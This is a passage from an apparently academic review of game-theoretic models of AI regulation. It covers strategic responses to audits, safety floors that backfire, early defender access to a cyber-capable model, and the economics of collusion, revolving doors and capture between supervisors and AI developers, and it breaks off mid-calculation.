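In *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) make the developer the follower. Their auditor examines several statistics about the harm a system does, such as how often a screening program wrongly flags members of each social group. To protect the people in the data, a trusted service adds random noise to each statistic before releasing it. *Differential privacy* requires enough noise that a released figure would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's record. A "privacy budget" limits how much the releases can reveal about individuals in total. Allocating more of it to one statistic makes that statistic more precise but leaves less for the others.

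The auditor moves first. It announces how it will divide among the statistics both the privacy budget and its capacity to follow up on what it sees. The developer observes this plan and then decides how much work to put into reducing each harm.

For each statistic *j*, let πⱼ be its share of the follow-up capacity and αⱼ a number from 0 to 1 for how informative the noisy figure is. Their product, ηⱼ = πⱼαⱼ, measures how well the auditor observes that harm. If gⱼ is the harm that remains after the developer's work, the developer minimises

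Σ ηⱼgⱼ + the cost of the work

The auditor minimises what Burnat and Davidson call the welfare-weighted observability gap:

B = Σ wⱼ(1 − ηⱼ)gⱼ

Here wⱼ is the importance to society of harm *j*. A harm adds most to the gap if it is large, important and poorly observed. Burnat and Davidson warn against reading B as the harm that the audit can be expected to miss, because ηⱼ is an index and not a probability of detection.

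Unlike the auditor, the developer counts a harm only as far as the auditor observes it. It works on each harm until further effort isn't worth the reduction in exposure, so it puts more effort into harms that are better observed. This would happen even without privacy noise. In that case ηⱼ would equal the auditor's share of follow-up, and the developer would still focus on the harms the auditor follows up most.

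The paper's worked example has three harms, each of size 1 before the developer acts, and the first matters three times as much as each of the others. The table compares two plans from the paper with a third that follows from the same formulas.

| Audit plan | First harm remaining | Each other harm remaining | Weighted total harm | Gap B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.84 | 0.84 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
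| 60% of follow-up and 80% of privacy budget on the first | 0.69 | 0.95 | 3.97 | 2.74 |
| Everything on the first | 0.58 | 1.00 | 3.73 | 2.09 |

The second plan reduces the gap by 17%, and the developer's opportunism helps, because it moves effort towards the harm that matters most. The unweighted total of the three harms rises from 2.51 to 2.59, so the improvement depends on the weights. The third plan does better still on the auditor's measure, but the developer then does nothing about the other two harms. If those harms fell on particular social groups, a regulator with a duty to protect everyone could not adopt such a plan. The regulator would have to set a minimum level of attention for each group, which the formula doesn't include.

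A strategic developer can also leave a larger gap than one that splits its effort evenly between harms. Burnat and Davidson prove that this happens when two harms are equally large, the developer spends its whole budget, and the harm that the auditor observes less well counts at least as much in the gap as the other. Work on each harm has diminishing returns, so the hours that the developer shifts to the better-observed harm would have done more good on the neglected one. Without these conditions, the gap can be larger or smaller than under an even split.

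### Auditing in proportion to harm

Burnat and Davidson show that auditing hardest where the most harm occurs is not always best. In their counterexample, two harms are equal in size and importance, so an auditor who follows this rule splits both its follow-up and its privacy budget evenly. The first statistic is easier to read through noise, because its informativeness initially rises twice as fast with the budget. At the even split it is already fairly clear, and a little more budget would improve it by 0.27 per unit, compared with 0.37 for the second. Moving some budget to the second statistic therefore shrinks the gap, even after the developer has adjusted.

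Splitting the privacy budget 0.85 to 1.15 instead of 1 to 1 lowers B only from about 0.948 to 0.943, roughly half of one per cent. The counterexample proves that auditing in proportion to harm isn't always the best plan, but in this case it is very nearly the best, and it is much easier to explain to a parliament or a court.

Anticipating the developer's response matters more in Burnat and Davidson's simulations, which compared a computer search for good audit plans with a rule that follows social importance. When the harms differed in importance, the search achieved a gap 13–20% smaller than the rule did. With the tightest privacy budget, the two performed about equally well. These figures assume that developers respond exactly as the model predicts, which Burnat and Davidson acknowledge real developers may not do.

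How much developers shift their effort from harms that an audit misses to harms that it detects depends mainly on whether they care only about what the auditor can see. A company that expects lawsuits or lost customers from the missed harms has a reason to work on those too, and will shift its effort less. The shift away from a missed harm should be largest when nobody can trace the harm back to the product.

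### How a safety floor can lower safety

AI products often pass through several companies before they reach a customer. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study two such companies: a *generalist* that builds a general-purpose model and a *specialist* that adapts it to a particular use, such as medical screening. The regulator moves first and announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for one or both of them. The companies then agree how to divide the revenue. The generalist sets the product's initial level of safety, and the specialist either raises it or leaves it unchanged. If either company withdraws, both get nothing.

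In the simplest case, safety is the product's only attribute and the revenue equals the final level of safety. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. Suppose the companies split the revenue equally.

Without regulation, the specialist receives half of every unit of revenue. When it has added an amount *x* of safety, its cost rises at a rate of 2*x*, so it stops where 2*x* = 1/2, or *x* = 1/4. The generalist knows that the specialist will add 1/4 regardless of the generalist's own contribution, so it makes the same calculation and also adds 1/4. The product reaches a safety level of 1/2, and each company earns 1/4 − 1/16 = 3/16, or about 0.19.

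Now suppose that the regulator imposes a safety floor of 0.49 on the specialist alone, slightly below the 0.50 that the product reaches without the floor. The generalist can then do no safety work and leave the specialist to supply the whole 0.49. The specialist's share of the revenue is 0.245 and its cost is 0.49² = 0.240, so it makes a tiny profit and stays in business. The generalist earns 0.245 at no cost, more than the 0.19 it earns without the floor. The floor therefore lowers the product's safety from 0.50 to 0.49.

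| Floor on generalist | Floor on specialist | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| none | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| none | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| none | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| none | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A floor *f* of up to 0.5 lets the generalist earn *f*/2 without doing anything. This exceeds 3/16 once *f* is above 0.375, so floors between 0.375 and 0.5 reduce safety, by up to a quarter of what the companies would have provided without a floor. Lower floors change nothing. Higher floors on the specialist alone do raise safety, but the generalist takes the profit.

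Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this shape, some floor below the unregulated level backfires however the revenue is split, as long as both companies get a share. The range of such floors is wider when the generalist's share is larger. In their version of the 0.49 case, the companies bargain over the split after they hear about the rule. The generalist then takes about 88% of the revenue and does half of the safety work, the specialist makes no profit, and safety again ends at 0.49.

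They also show that floors of 0.5 on the generalist and 1 on the specialist double safety and raise each company's earnings from 0.19 to 0.25. The companies could have chosen these levels themselves, but neither could trust the other to do so. Each pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue that work brings in, so each does too little. The specialist moves last and would break any promise to do more unless a rule made it binding.

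In this example, safety levels of 0.5 and 1 maximise the companies' joint profit. Even floors of 0.75 and 1.5 would leave each company with the same profit as no regulation, with three times the safety. So a company that asks for regulation may want its business partners to do their share, though it may also prefer rules that fall mainly on them.

Laufer and colleagues used a computer to solve 49,686 instances of a larger version of the model that includes performance as well as safety. Both effects appeared again. In one example with three specialists, a floor of 1.2 on the specialists alone lowered safety in two of the three fields. Adding a floor of 0.8 on the generalist prevented this.

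These results depend on customers paying more for safer products. If customers can't tell a well-tested system from a hastily tested one, as in the running example, the generalist does no safety work even without a floor, so a weak floor can't lead it to do less. The companies wouldn't profit from tougher floors either. The backfiring effect is therefore most plausible where buyers can judge safety reasonably well, such as when a hospital system buys software after long trials.

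The other important assumption is that companies always comply, so nobody has to inspect them. Suppose the law sets a floor of 1 for the specialist, but the supervisor quietly accepts 0.4. If the generalist expects this, the companies behave as though the floor were 0.4, and the product ends up less safe than with no law. Laufer and colleagues don't consider lax enforcement, but judging by their numbers, it could make a good rule harmful.

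### When the laboratory leads

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) makes the AI laboratory the leader and leaves out the regulator. The laboratory has a new model that helps people both repair and attack software. The laboratory commits to a release window, a number of weeks during which only the defenders can use the model. A window of zero is an ordinary public release. The laboratory can also withhold the model from everybody.

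A defender and an attacker then race to repair or exploit flaws in software. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the patch once it ships. Each player attempts one step a week, and its chance of success depends on which model it has. The laboratory's payoff is the defender's welfare minus a penalty for each week of delay.

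Nobody can observe these chances directly. Landolt and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.1, play a panel of five security experts who estimated them from published test results. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the company Anthropic, the panel's average estimates were 31% for finding a flaw, 26% for writing an exploit, 31% for writing a patch and 37% for testing it. A step that succeeds with probability *k* takes 1/*k* weeks on average, and shipping takes one week. So with this model,

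attack: 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7 weeks

patch: 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10 weeks

If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, its chances are 22% and 14%, and an attack takes about 12 weeks. Early access therefore puts the typical patch ahead of the typical attack. (This simple sum ignores attacks that start from the patch itself.)

Giving both sides a better model doesn't have this effect. When both move from GPT-4o, a much older OpenAI model, to Mythos Preview, the modeled frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's welfare barely changes. Both sides get faster, but users install patches as slowly as before, so an attacker who is ready earlier has more time to do damage. Landolt and colleagues conclude that the gap in capability between the two sides matters more than their shared level of capability.

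For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws, the laboratory's best window is 24 weeks, and the frequency of attacks is 0.27 instead of 0.34. With one flaw, the median best window is only 12 weeks, so the exact length is unreliable. The case for having some window is stronger. When Landolt and colleagues varied the panel's estimates within their uncertainty, a window beat both public release and a complete embargo in 95% of the trials for this step, and in at least 80% for each earlier one. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, and Mozilla reportedly used it to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the public release.

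This is one case of a laboratory acting roughly as the model recommends, and it is little evidence about laboratories in general. Landolt and colleagues could not observe the cost of delay, so they set it at 0.05 per week, where 1 is the damage from a week of attacks on wholly unprotected users. They chose this figure from the range in which the length of the window is a real decision. The laboratory in the model counts the defender's losses in full. One that counted only a quarter of them would act as though delay cost 0.2 per week, and would tend to choose a shorter window. The 24 weeks are therefore better read as advice to a public-spirited laboratory than as a forecast of what a commercial one will do.

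### Supervisors without interests of their own

A deal for lax supervision requires a supervisor who wants something in return and a developer who can provide it. No supervisor in these five models wants anything in return.

In the model of Zhang and colleagues, the regulator minimises a loss that depends only on the state of AI and on the rules, so it would gain nothing from a company's gift. In one variant, which they call an incentive game, the regulator rewards the company for good conduct, so the payment goes in the opposite direction from a bribe. The auditing organisation in the model of Kim and colleagues wants only to limit harm, and the one form of collusion they mention is among the annotators who supply feedback. The regulator in the model of Laufer and colleagues has no payoff; it announces minimum standards and the companies obey. The model of Landolt and colleagues has no supervisor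 and assumes goodwill in the laboratory instead, so it doesn't fit the usual description of such models as assuming a benevolent or fixed supervisor.

Burnat and Davidson come closest to addressing the problem. They assume that the auditor uses society's weights, but in discussing misuse they warn that an industry body with commercial ties to a developer could design audits that protect the developer. They suggest independent scrutiny of the weights and publication of the audit's design. Their equations also allow the auditor to favour the developer more crudely, by leaving the privacy budget unspent, though they don't discuss this. Every statistic would then be pure noise and the developer would do no safety work, while the auditor could claim to be protecting people's privacy.

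## When do the supervisor and the developer both gain from lax oversight?

Without a deal, the supervisor and the developer in the running example together lose 7 per round if the supervisor can't commit, and 6.6 if it can. If the developer always cut corners and the supervisor never inspected, their joint loss would fall to 5, while the rest of the public would lose 15. Both could therefore gain from lax oversight if the developer passed enough of its savings on to the supervisor. They would also need a suitable means of payment and a reason to trust each other.

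### Binding agreements

The inspection game is *non-cooperative*, because each player chooses alone. In a *cooperative game*, the players can make binding agreements. Analysts first work out what each group of players, or coalition, can achieve by acting together, and then study which coalitions will form and how their members will divide the gain.

An agreement can be cooperative whatever its effect on outsiders. Neighbours who share the cost of a fence cooperate in this sense, and so do members of a price-fixing cartel. A supervisor and a developer can likewise cooperate for the public's benefit or at its expense. It is hard to tell which from outside, because friendly meetings and few prosecutions are likely either way.

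### Cooperation that serves the public

Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, argues for flexible enforcement because general rules fit individual companies badly. One California manufacturer convinced the local air pollution agency that switching to a thicker oil would cut emissions more than the legally required scrubber, and saved millions of dollars. Companies that expect help from an agency are also more likely to tell it about new problems that no rule covers. The agency can then move inspectors from reliable companies to unreliable ones. These arguments seem at least as strong for AI, where developers often learn of a new danger before anyone has written a rule about it.

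Such cooperation is risky for both sides, as Scholz illustrates with rough estimates from two California cases and two hypothetical variations. Each cell shows the pollution removed per year and the company's annual cost.

| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces the letter of the law |
|---|---|---|
| **Company cooperates** | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| **Company evades** | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

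If the agency and the company meet only once, the agency removes 25 more tons by being strict, whatever the company does, and the company saves $1 million by evading, whatever the agency does. So the agency is strict and the company evades (the bottom-right cell), although both prefer the top-left cell. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The agency and the company can sustain cooperation if they meet repeatedly. An agency that turns strict gains 25 tons once, but if the company then evades for good, the agency loses 25 tons in every later round. The agency therefore does at least as well by cooperating if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. The same condition applies to the company, which would save $1 million once by evading and then lose $1 million in every later round. Scholz recommends that the agency punish evasion promptly and forgive a company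 that returns to cooperation.

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, accept this argument but point out that the same conditions favour corruption. They cite a study of 96 Australian agencies, which found that agencies were more likely to avoid prosecuting companies if they regulated few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back repeatedly, and recruited many inspectors from that industry. Regular contact builds trust, but it also lets an inspector and a company gradually find out whether the other is open to a corrupt bargain. Oversight of the most advanced AI has several of these features, since there are few developers and people with the necessary skills often come from them.

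A related Australian study, using admittedly speculative data, found that corruption was more likely in agencies that had close relations with their industry and also punished companies regularly. This makes sense, because companies don't need to bribe a supervisor for leniency if it never punishes anyone.

### What a lax deal is worth

The table compares four arrangements in the running example. The third assumes that the developer pays the supervisor 5 per round.

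| | Supervisor | Developer | Rest of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal, no commitment | −1 | −6 | −1.2 |
| No deal, with commitment | −0.6 | −6 | 0 |
| Lax deal with a payment of 5 | 0 | −5 | −15 |
| Compliance without inspections | 0 | −6 | 0 |

A lax deal creates a surplus of 2 for the pair if the alternative is the game without commitment, and 1.6 if the supervisor could otherwise commit. In general, a lax deal beats the game without commitment when

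cost of safety work + cost of an inspection > harm that the supervisor feels

which in the example is 6 + 1 > 5. The harm to the rest of the public does not appear in this condition. If a cut did damage of 1,000 and the supervisor still felt only 5 of it, the deal would be just as attractive.

The penalty doesn't appear either, because without commitment the developer loses 6 on average whatever the penalty is. With commitment the penalty matters a little, since a penalty of 20 halves the necessary inspections and shrinks the surplus from 1.6 to 1.3.

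The supervisor needs a payment of at least 4 to accept the deal, since the deal raises its loss, before payment, from 1 to 5. The developer will pay at most 6, the cost of the safety work it avoids. If they bargain as equals and split the surplus of 2, the payment is 5 and each gains 1. If the supervisor could commit without the deal, it would need at least 4.4, and an equal split would give a payment of 5.2.

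The supervisor and the developer could also make the honest deal described earlier, in which the developer complies fully in return for no inspections. Their joint loss would then be 6, so the lax deal is better for them only because the supervisor feels less than 6 of the harm. A supervisor that felt 6.5 would still prefer some lax deals to no deal, but both sides could do better by agreeing on full compliance.

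However, the honest agreement is harder to keep than the lax one, because the supervisor cannot tell whether the developer is doing the safety work without inspecting. In the lax deal, each side can see whether the other has kept its promise, because the developer knows whether an inspector came and the supervisor knows whether it got paid.

This is collusion agreed in advance, which Bac and Kucuksenel distinguish from hiding a finding. Hiding a finding can be worth even more. Once an inspector has found a cut, silence saves the developer the penalty of 10, while the supervisor loses 5 because the harm now goes ahead. The surplus is 5, and splitting it equally puts the price of silence at 7.5. Doubling the penalty to 20 would triple the surplus, so harsher penalties increase the gain from suppressing findings.

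### Why the public doesn't outbid the developer

Suppose the public could also make binding agreements with the supervisor and the developer. Those two jointly lose 5 under the lax deal and 6 under compliance without inspections. By offering them a little more than 1, the public could make both prefer compliance and would save itself 15. Even if the supervisor had to keep inspecting 60% of the time to ensure compliance, the payment would be only a little over 1.6.

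The public can't make this offer, partly because it is made up of so many people. Tirole notes, drawing on the economist Mancur Olson, that consumers know little about a firm and its supervisor and may not be willing to spend time or money finding out more. Each would bear the full burden of watching but get only a tiny share of the benefit. Most also wouldn't know that a deal existed. A standing reward for supervisors that turned down lax deals wouldn't help much, because a supervisor that nobody had approached could claim it as easily as one that had refused a large payment.

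Ayres and Braithwaite would have a chosen interest group represent the public, with access to the supervisor's information, a seat at negotiations and the right to sue. A government can also try to use the supervisor's pay to outbid the developer, but it then has to decide in advance what to reward.

### Deals that no court will enforce

A supervisor can't sue a developer for an unpaid bribe. If the two met only once, each would break the deal. After taking the money, the supervisor would rather inspect and lose 1 than stay away and lose 5. The developer would rather keep the money if it was sure no inspector would come.

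Tirole points to repeated dealings as a common way of enforcing such bargains. Suppose that in every round the developer pays *t* and cuts corners while the supervisor stays away, with both acting at the same time. If either side cheats, the deal ends for good and they return to the equilibrium without commitment. Let *b* be the *discount factor*, the value a player puts on each round as a fraction of the value of the one before. *Tripartism* (1991), an earlier article by Ayres and Braithwaite, quotes Scholz's definition of this factor as the ordinary discount on future rewards multiplied by the perceived chance of another round.

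A supervisor that takes the payment and inspects anyway gains 4 in that round. In each later round it loses 1, where the deal would have given it *t* − 5, so it is worse off by *t* − 4. It keeps to the deal if

(*t* − 4) × *b*/(1 − *b*) ≥ 4, so *b* ≥ 4/*t*

A developer that withholds the payment gains *t* once. It then loses 6 per round instead of *t*, so it keeps to the deal if

(6 − *t*) × *b*/(1 − *b*) ≥ *t*, so *b* ≥ *t*/6

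A larger payment makes the supervisor more reliable and the developer less so. The deal requires the least patience when the two conditions give the same minimum discount factor. This happens when 4/*t* = *t*/6, which gives a payment of about 4.9 and a discount factor of about 0.82.

If the supervisor and the developer have different discount factors, some payment will sustain the deal as long as the product of the factors is at least 4/6. A patient developer can therefore make up for a supervisor who may soon leave. With a discount factor of 0.95, the developer can credibly promise up to 5.7 per round, which is enough for a supervisor with a discount factor of just over 0.70.

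The earlier calculation on reputation showed that a supervisor needs a discount factor of at least about 0.71 to keep a public promise to inspect. Patience can sustain both honest commitments and corrupt deals, so an agency's long life or high discount factor does not show which it has made. Repeated games usually have many equilibria when players are patient, a result called the folk theorem, and honest inspection is one of them here.

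If the developer pays only after the supervisor has skipped the inspection, the supervisor cannot take the money and then inspect. A payment of 4 is then enough, and only the developer has to be patient, with a discount factor of at least 0.67. However, the supervisor must now trust the developer to pay.

### Why a job can work better than a bribe

De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, study this problem of trust when a long-lived company faces a succession of officials, each of whom checks one product and then leaves. An official who finds a product unsafe can sometimes hide the evidence, at some personal sacrifice. The company can promise officials who report nothing bad a well-paid job after they leave.

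The promise is credible because a company's hiring is public. If the company disappoints one lenient official, later officials will notice and report truthfully. In the model, the company can sustain the arrangement if its discount factor is at least

*c* / (*q*(1 − η)*G* + *q*η*c*)

Here *q* is the chance that the product is unsafe, *G* is the company's gain from approval, *c* is the official's cost of hiding evidence, and η is the chance that the evidence is impossible to hide. In De Chiara and Schwarz's illustration, the threshold is low, about 0.23, because *G* is 20 while *c* is 0.5.

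A secret bribe fails in the same model. The next official can't see whether the company paid the previous one, so the company loses nothing by keeping the money, and officials who foresee this report truthfully. Paying in advance doesn't solve the problem, because an official who already has the money gains nothing more by hiding evidence. (Secret bribes could work if officials passed messages to their successors at no cost or risk, which seems unlikely.)

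A job also lets the company plausibly claim that it hired the official for their expertise. The company and the official may not need to discuss the arrangement at all if officials can see how their lenient predecessors fared. Investigators may then find no agreement, because nobody made one explicitly.

De Chiara and Schwarz find that their results also hold when each official deals with the company several times, as long as no official stays for ever. But secrecy is less of an obstacle if a testing institute lasts as long as the developer and the payments benefit the institute itself, because it then knows from its own experience whether the developer pays. Laws against bribery may still push the institute and the developer towards jobs and other favours that are easier to explain.

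### What a developer can offer

Money is the easiest kind of side payment to analyse, but Tirole expects most side payments to take other forms because money is too easy to use as evidence. His examples include defence contractors who hire officials they have dealt with, take the blame for officials' failures, or don't openly oppose decisions they think are wrong. An AI developer could similarly praise a testing institute's work in public, or not complain about it to ministers.

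A favour may be worth less to the supervisor than it costs the developer, for example when a developer funds a research programme that a testing institute didn't particularly want. Let *f* be the value the supervisor gets from each unit the developer spends. The supervisor needs to receive at least 4 and the developer will spend at most 6, so a deal is possible only if *f* is at least 4/6, or two thirds, however patient the two sides are. Above that, a deal in the repeated game requires a discount factor of at least √(4/(6*f*)).

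| Value to the supervisor per unit spent | Developer's spending per round | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | no deal possible | no deal possible |
| 0.7 | 5.9 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 5.5 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 4.9 | 0.82 |
| 1.5 | 4.0 | 0.67 |
| 2.0 | 3.5 | 0.58 |

In *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort derive this loss within their model rather than treating it as fixed, as economists often do. They find that it depends on, among other things, how much the two sides stand to gain by colluding and how accurate the supervision is.

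The last two rows of the table matter because some favours are worth more to the supervisor than they cost the developer. Suppose a developer offers a former official 5 more than any other employer would, and the official's knowledge brings in 3 of extra profit. The job is then worth 5 to the official but costs the developer only 2. De Chiara and Schwarz similarly assume that former officials are valuable employees. Brezis and Weiss (1997) describe a later job as an implicit bribe if it pays more than the regulator could otherwise earn.

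A job also goes to one person, whereas much of the blame for a disaster falls on the institution. If an official personally bears only a fifth of the supervisor's losses, both from harm and from inspections, the smallest acceptable payment falls from 4 to 0.8. The developer still saves 6, so even a very wasteful favour could be enough. *Corporations and Regulators*, a research summary from the New England Complex Systems Institute, similarly calls capture virtually certain when a corporation's benefits far outweigh the regulator's costs.

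ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023) gives some evidence that the prospect of later jobs influences officials, using the employment records of 22 million US federal employees over two decades. Employees whose salaries exceed a threshold face restrictions after they leave, including a one-year ban on contacting their former agency about its business. Unusually many employees earned just under the threshold, which suggests that they wanted to keep their options for outside jobs open. Regulators in this group pursued fewer enforcement actions and reduced the compliance costs of many rules. This is good evidence that some officials care about their next job, but weaker evidence that they make deals with industry, since officials who plan to join an industry may also sympathise with it.

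### Dependence on access

Access to a developer's systems can work as a side payment even if the developer never offers anything in return for leniency. A supervisor without the legal power to demand access can only test what the developer agrees to show it. The supervisor knows that the developer can end the arrangement after a strict inspection.

Suppose that access is worth *A* per round to the supervisor in expertise, reputation and funding, quite apart from any harm it prevents. If the supervisor is strict once, it catches a cut and saves 4. If the developer then shuts it out and cuts corners for good, the supervisor loses 5 in every later round, as it would have done by staying lax, and it also loses *A*. It therefore stays lax if

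*A* × *b*/(1 − *b*) ≥ 4

With a discount factor of 0.9, access worth 0.44 per round is enough to keep a supervisor quiet if it depends on voluntary access. A paid supervisor needs at least 4 per round because, unlike the first, it could go back to ordinary inspections if the deal broke down.

The calculation assumes that the developer can shut the supervisor out without harming itself. The threat to do so is weaker if customers or politicians would punish the developer for it, and disappears if the supervisor has a legal right of entry. A supervisor may also have an innocent reason to stay on good terms with developers. If it learns about dangers mainly from what they volunteer, a harsh response to one disclosure may discourage the next. Some restraint can therefore serve the public, but a supervisor can give this reason whether or not it is true.

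### How revolving doors can raise effort

The prospect of a job in the industry can also make officials work harder. Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, gives two reasons: officials who build up expertise to become employable may also regulate better, and they may regulate more aggressively to show companies how capable they are. Both seem plausible for AI, because developers want to hire people who can find flaws in their safeguards.

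Che also argues that tolerating some collusion can help, since an official who hopes to sell a finding has to look for one first, and the sale may then fall through. Suppose that in the running example, an inspector who finds a cut manages to sell silence half the time, for 7.5. Inspecting is now more rewarding, so in equilibrium the supervisor inspects 69% of the time instead of 60%, and the developer cuts corners 16% of the time instead of 20%. But half of the discovered cuts still do harm, so harm occurs in 10.5% of rounds, up from 8%. Che shows that collusion can benefit the government in his model, but the benefit of the extra effort has to outweigh the harm from suppressed findings, which it doesn't in this example.

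In *Behind the Revolving Door* (Salant, 1995), the benefit comes through investment. When managers and regulators serve finite terms that end together, firms have very little incentive to invest. Staggered terms and the prospect of later jobs can strengthen that incentive, because each side can then respond to the other's past actions.

The evidence that De Chiara and Schwarz review is mixed. Kempf found that more accurate credit rating analysts at Moody's were more likely to join the banks whose securities the agency rated, but also that analysts who rated particular deals too favourably were more likely to join a bank involved in those deals. DeHaan and co-authors found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined law firms had, if anything, enforced the rules more aggressively, though those who went to firms in Washington tended to be laxer.

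The future employer's needs may explain part of this difference. A law firm that defends clients against an agency has good reason to hire someone who was formidable there. A company under investigation may just want the investigation to end. Developers could have either motive, so we can't infer much from a revolving door without knowing what kind of official gets hired.

### Error, sympathy and collusion

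A supervisor may also miss a cut in safety work because its test failed, or because it has come to share the industry's view of what is dangerous. A clean inspection report looks the same in these cases as it does after a bribe. Better tests would fix only the first problem, and a ban on supervisors later working for developers is a remedy for bribery, not for bad tests.

Ayres and Braithwaite represent a shared view by letting the agency's payoff become a weighted average of its own payoff and the company's. In the running example, let *a* be the weight on the developer's payoff. An inspection of a developer that has cut corners still saves the supervisor 4 on its own account, but it now also counts the developer's loss of 10. The supervisor prefers to inspect only if

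4(1 − *a*) ≥ 10*a*, so *a* ≤ 2/7

If the weight exceeds about 29%, the supervisor never inspects, even if nobody pays it. At a weight of 20%, the developer cuts corners 40% of the time instead of 20%, and undetected cuts double from 8% to 16%. Sympathy is also better for the developer than a lax deal, because it saves the full 6 without making a payment each round. Ayres and Braithwaite assume that companies can win this sympathy through lobbying, which in their model includes bribes, well-prepared submissions and friendships with regulators.

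Some sympathy for the company can help the public. An agency that ignores a company's costs may insist on the redundant scrubber in Scholz's example, and giving those costs some weight makes it stop. Ayres and Braithwaite call this efficient capture. But the right amount of sympathy is hard to find. If 25 tons of pollution are worth $1 million, Scholz's agency has no immediate reason to harass a cooperative company, or to punish one that evades, once it gives more than a third of the weight to the company's payoff.

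Patterns across many cases can help to distinguish the causes of lax oversight. Honest errors should be equally common among companies that reward the supervisor and those that don't, and should include false alarms as well as missed problems. A supervisor that shares the industry's view will be lenient even towards companies that offer it nothing, while a corrupt one favours companies that reward it.

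De Chiara and Schwarz describe a study by Tabakovic and Wollmann that comes close to testing whether the prospect of a job makes regulators lenient. US patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. Those patents received substantially fewer citations, which suggests that the examiners had applied a lower standard. The gap narrowed when outside events such as recessions made hiring less likely. Recessions have no obvious effect on an examiner's competence or sympathy for a particular firm, so the narrowing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced the examiners' decisions.

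The study needed large numbers of similar decisions. At least six law firms filed more than 10,000 applications each over the 15 years it covered. An AI supervisor that makes a few dozen quite different evaluations a year won't produce comparable data, so outsiders will find it very hard to tell from its decisions alone whether it was unlucky, sympathetic or bought.

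## Can supervisors be paid or organised so that collusion does not pay?

Outsiders can rarely prove afterwards that a supervisor agreed to be lenient, so it would be better to choose pay under which no such deal benefits both sides. Economists call this *collusion-proof* pay, and a flat salary does not qualify. Tirole gives the example of a production engineer who samples a worker's output for faulty pieces. If nobody can secretly reward the engineer, a flat salary is enough, because the engineer gains nothing by lying. But if the worker can return a favour, an engineer on a flat salary has no reason to refuse even a small reward for lying. If the owner has no other information about quality, the owner then does best not to hire an engineer.

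### The three-level model

The published version of 1986 is more precise, and Wu (2010), in *A note on hierarchies and bureaucracies*, restates it compactly. A principal owns a business, an agent does the work, and a supervisor only gathers information. The profit is the agent's productivity plus the agent's effort:

*x* = θ + *e*

Only the agent sees its effort. Productivity is either low or high, and the agent knows which before choosing how hard to work. The supervisor sometimes learns the productivity and sometimes learns nothing, so there are four possible states.

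| State | Productivity | What the supervisor learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | that it is low |
| 2 | low | nothing |
| 3 | high | nothing |
| 4 | high | that it is high |

In this model, supervisors can hide evidence but cannot forge it. A supervisor who has proof can either show it or claim to have found nothing. Without proof, the supervisor can only report finding nothing.

The principal first offers the agent and the supervisor a contract. They then receive their information, the agent chooses how much effort to make, the profit is realised, and the supervisor reports. Finally, the principal pays each of them an amount that depends on the profit and the report.

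Suppose that productivity is 10 or 12, and that effort *e* costs the agent *e*²/10. The principal wants a profit of 14 from a low-productivity agent. This takes an effort of 4, which costs the agent 1.6, so the pay must be at least 1.6. A high-productivity agent could also deliver 14 for that pay, with an effort of only 2 at a cost of 0.4, and keep 1.2. To get a profit of 17 from this agent, the principal therefore has to pay 3.7, which covers the 2.5 that the effort costs and the 1.2 that the agent could have kept by delivering only 14.

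If the supervisor proves that the agent's productivity is high, the principal can pay the agent 2.5, which is 1.2 less than without the proof. The agent would therefore pay the supervisor up to 1.2 to hide it. To make reporting worth more than silence, the principal must pay the supervisor at least 1.2 more for this proof than for an empty report.

The reward would use up the whole saving if the principal couldn't lower the supervisor's basic salary in return. If the proof turns up one time in four, the reward is worth 0.3 on average, and a supervisor who doesn't mind risk will accept a salary that is 0.3 lower, so collusion costs the principal nothing. A supervisor who dislikes risk wants compensation for the uncertain income, and in the extreme case this compensation makes the supervisor's information worthless. Most officials are presumably somewhere in between.

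Wu claims that the model contains an error that undermines the whole 1986 paper. The principal cannot tell state 2 from state 3, Wu argues, so it makes no sense to give the agent different wages in the two states, as this condition does:

*W*₃ − *g*(*e*₃) ≥ *W*₂ − *g*(*e*₂ − Δθ)

Here *W* is the agent's wage in each state, *g* is the cost of effort and Δθ is the difference in productivity. The objection fails because the principal sees the profit. In the example, the principal pays 1.6 for a profit of 14 and 3.7 for a profit of 17 without knowing the state. The condition only requires that a high-productivity agent do at least as well by delivering 17 as by delivering 14, and here the agent is left with 1.2 after the cost of effort in either case. In Wu's own summary, wages depend on profit. The objection would be right only if both types of agent produced the same profit.

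### The price of an honest report

In the running example, the fact that the agent wants to hide is a cut corner. Silence about a proven cut is worth 10 to the developer and costs the supervisor 5, so a reward *R* for reporting prevents the deal if

*R* + 5 ≥ 10, so *R* ≥ 5

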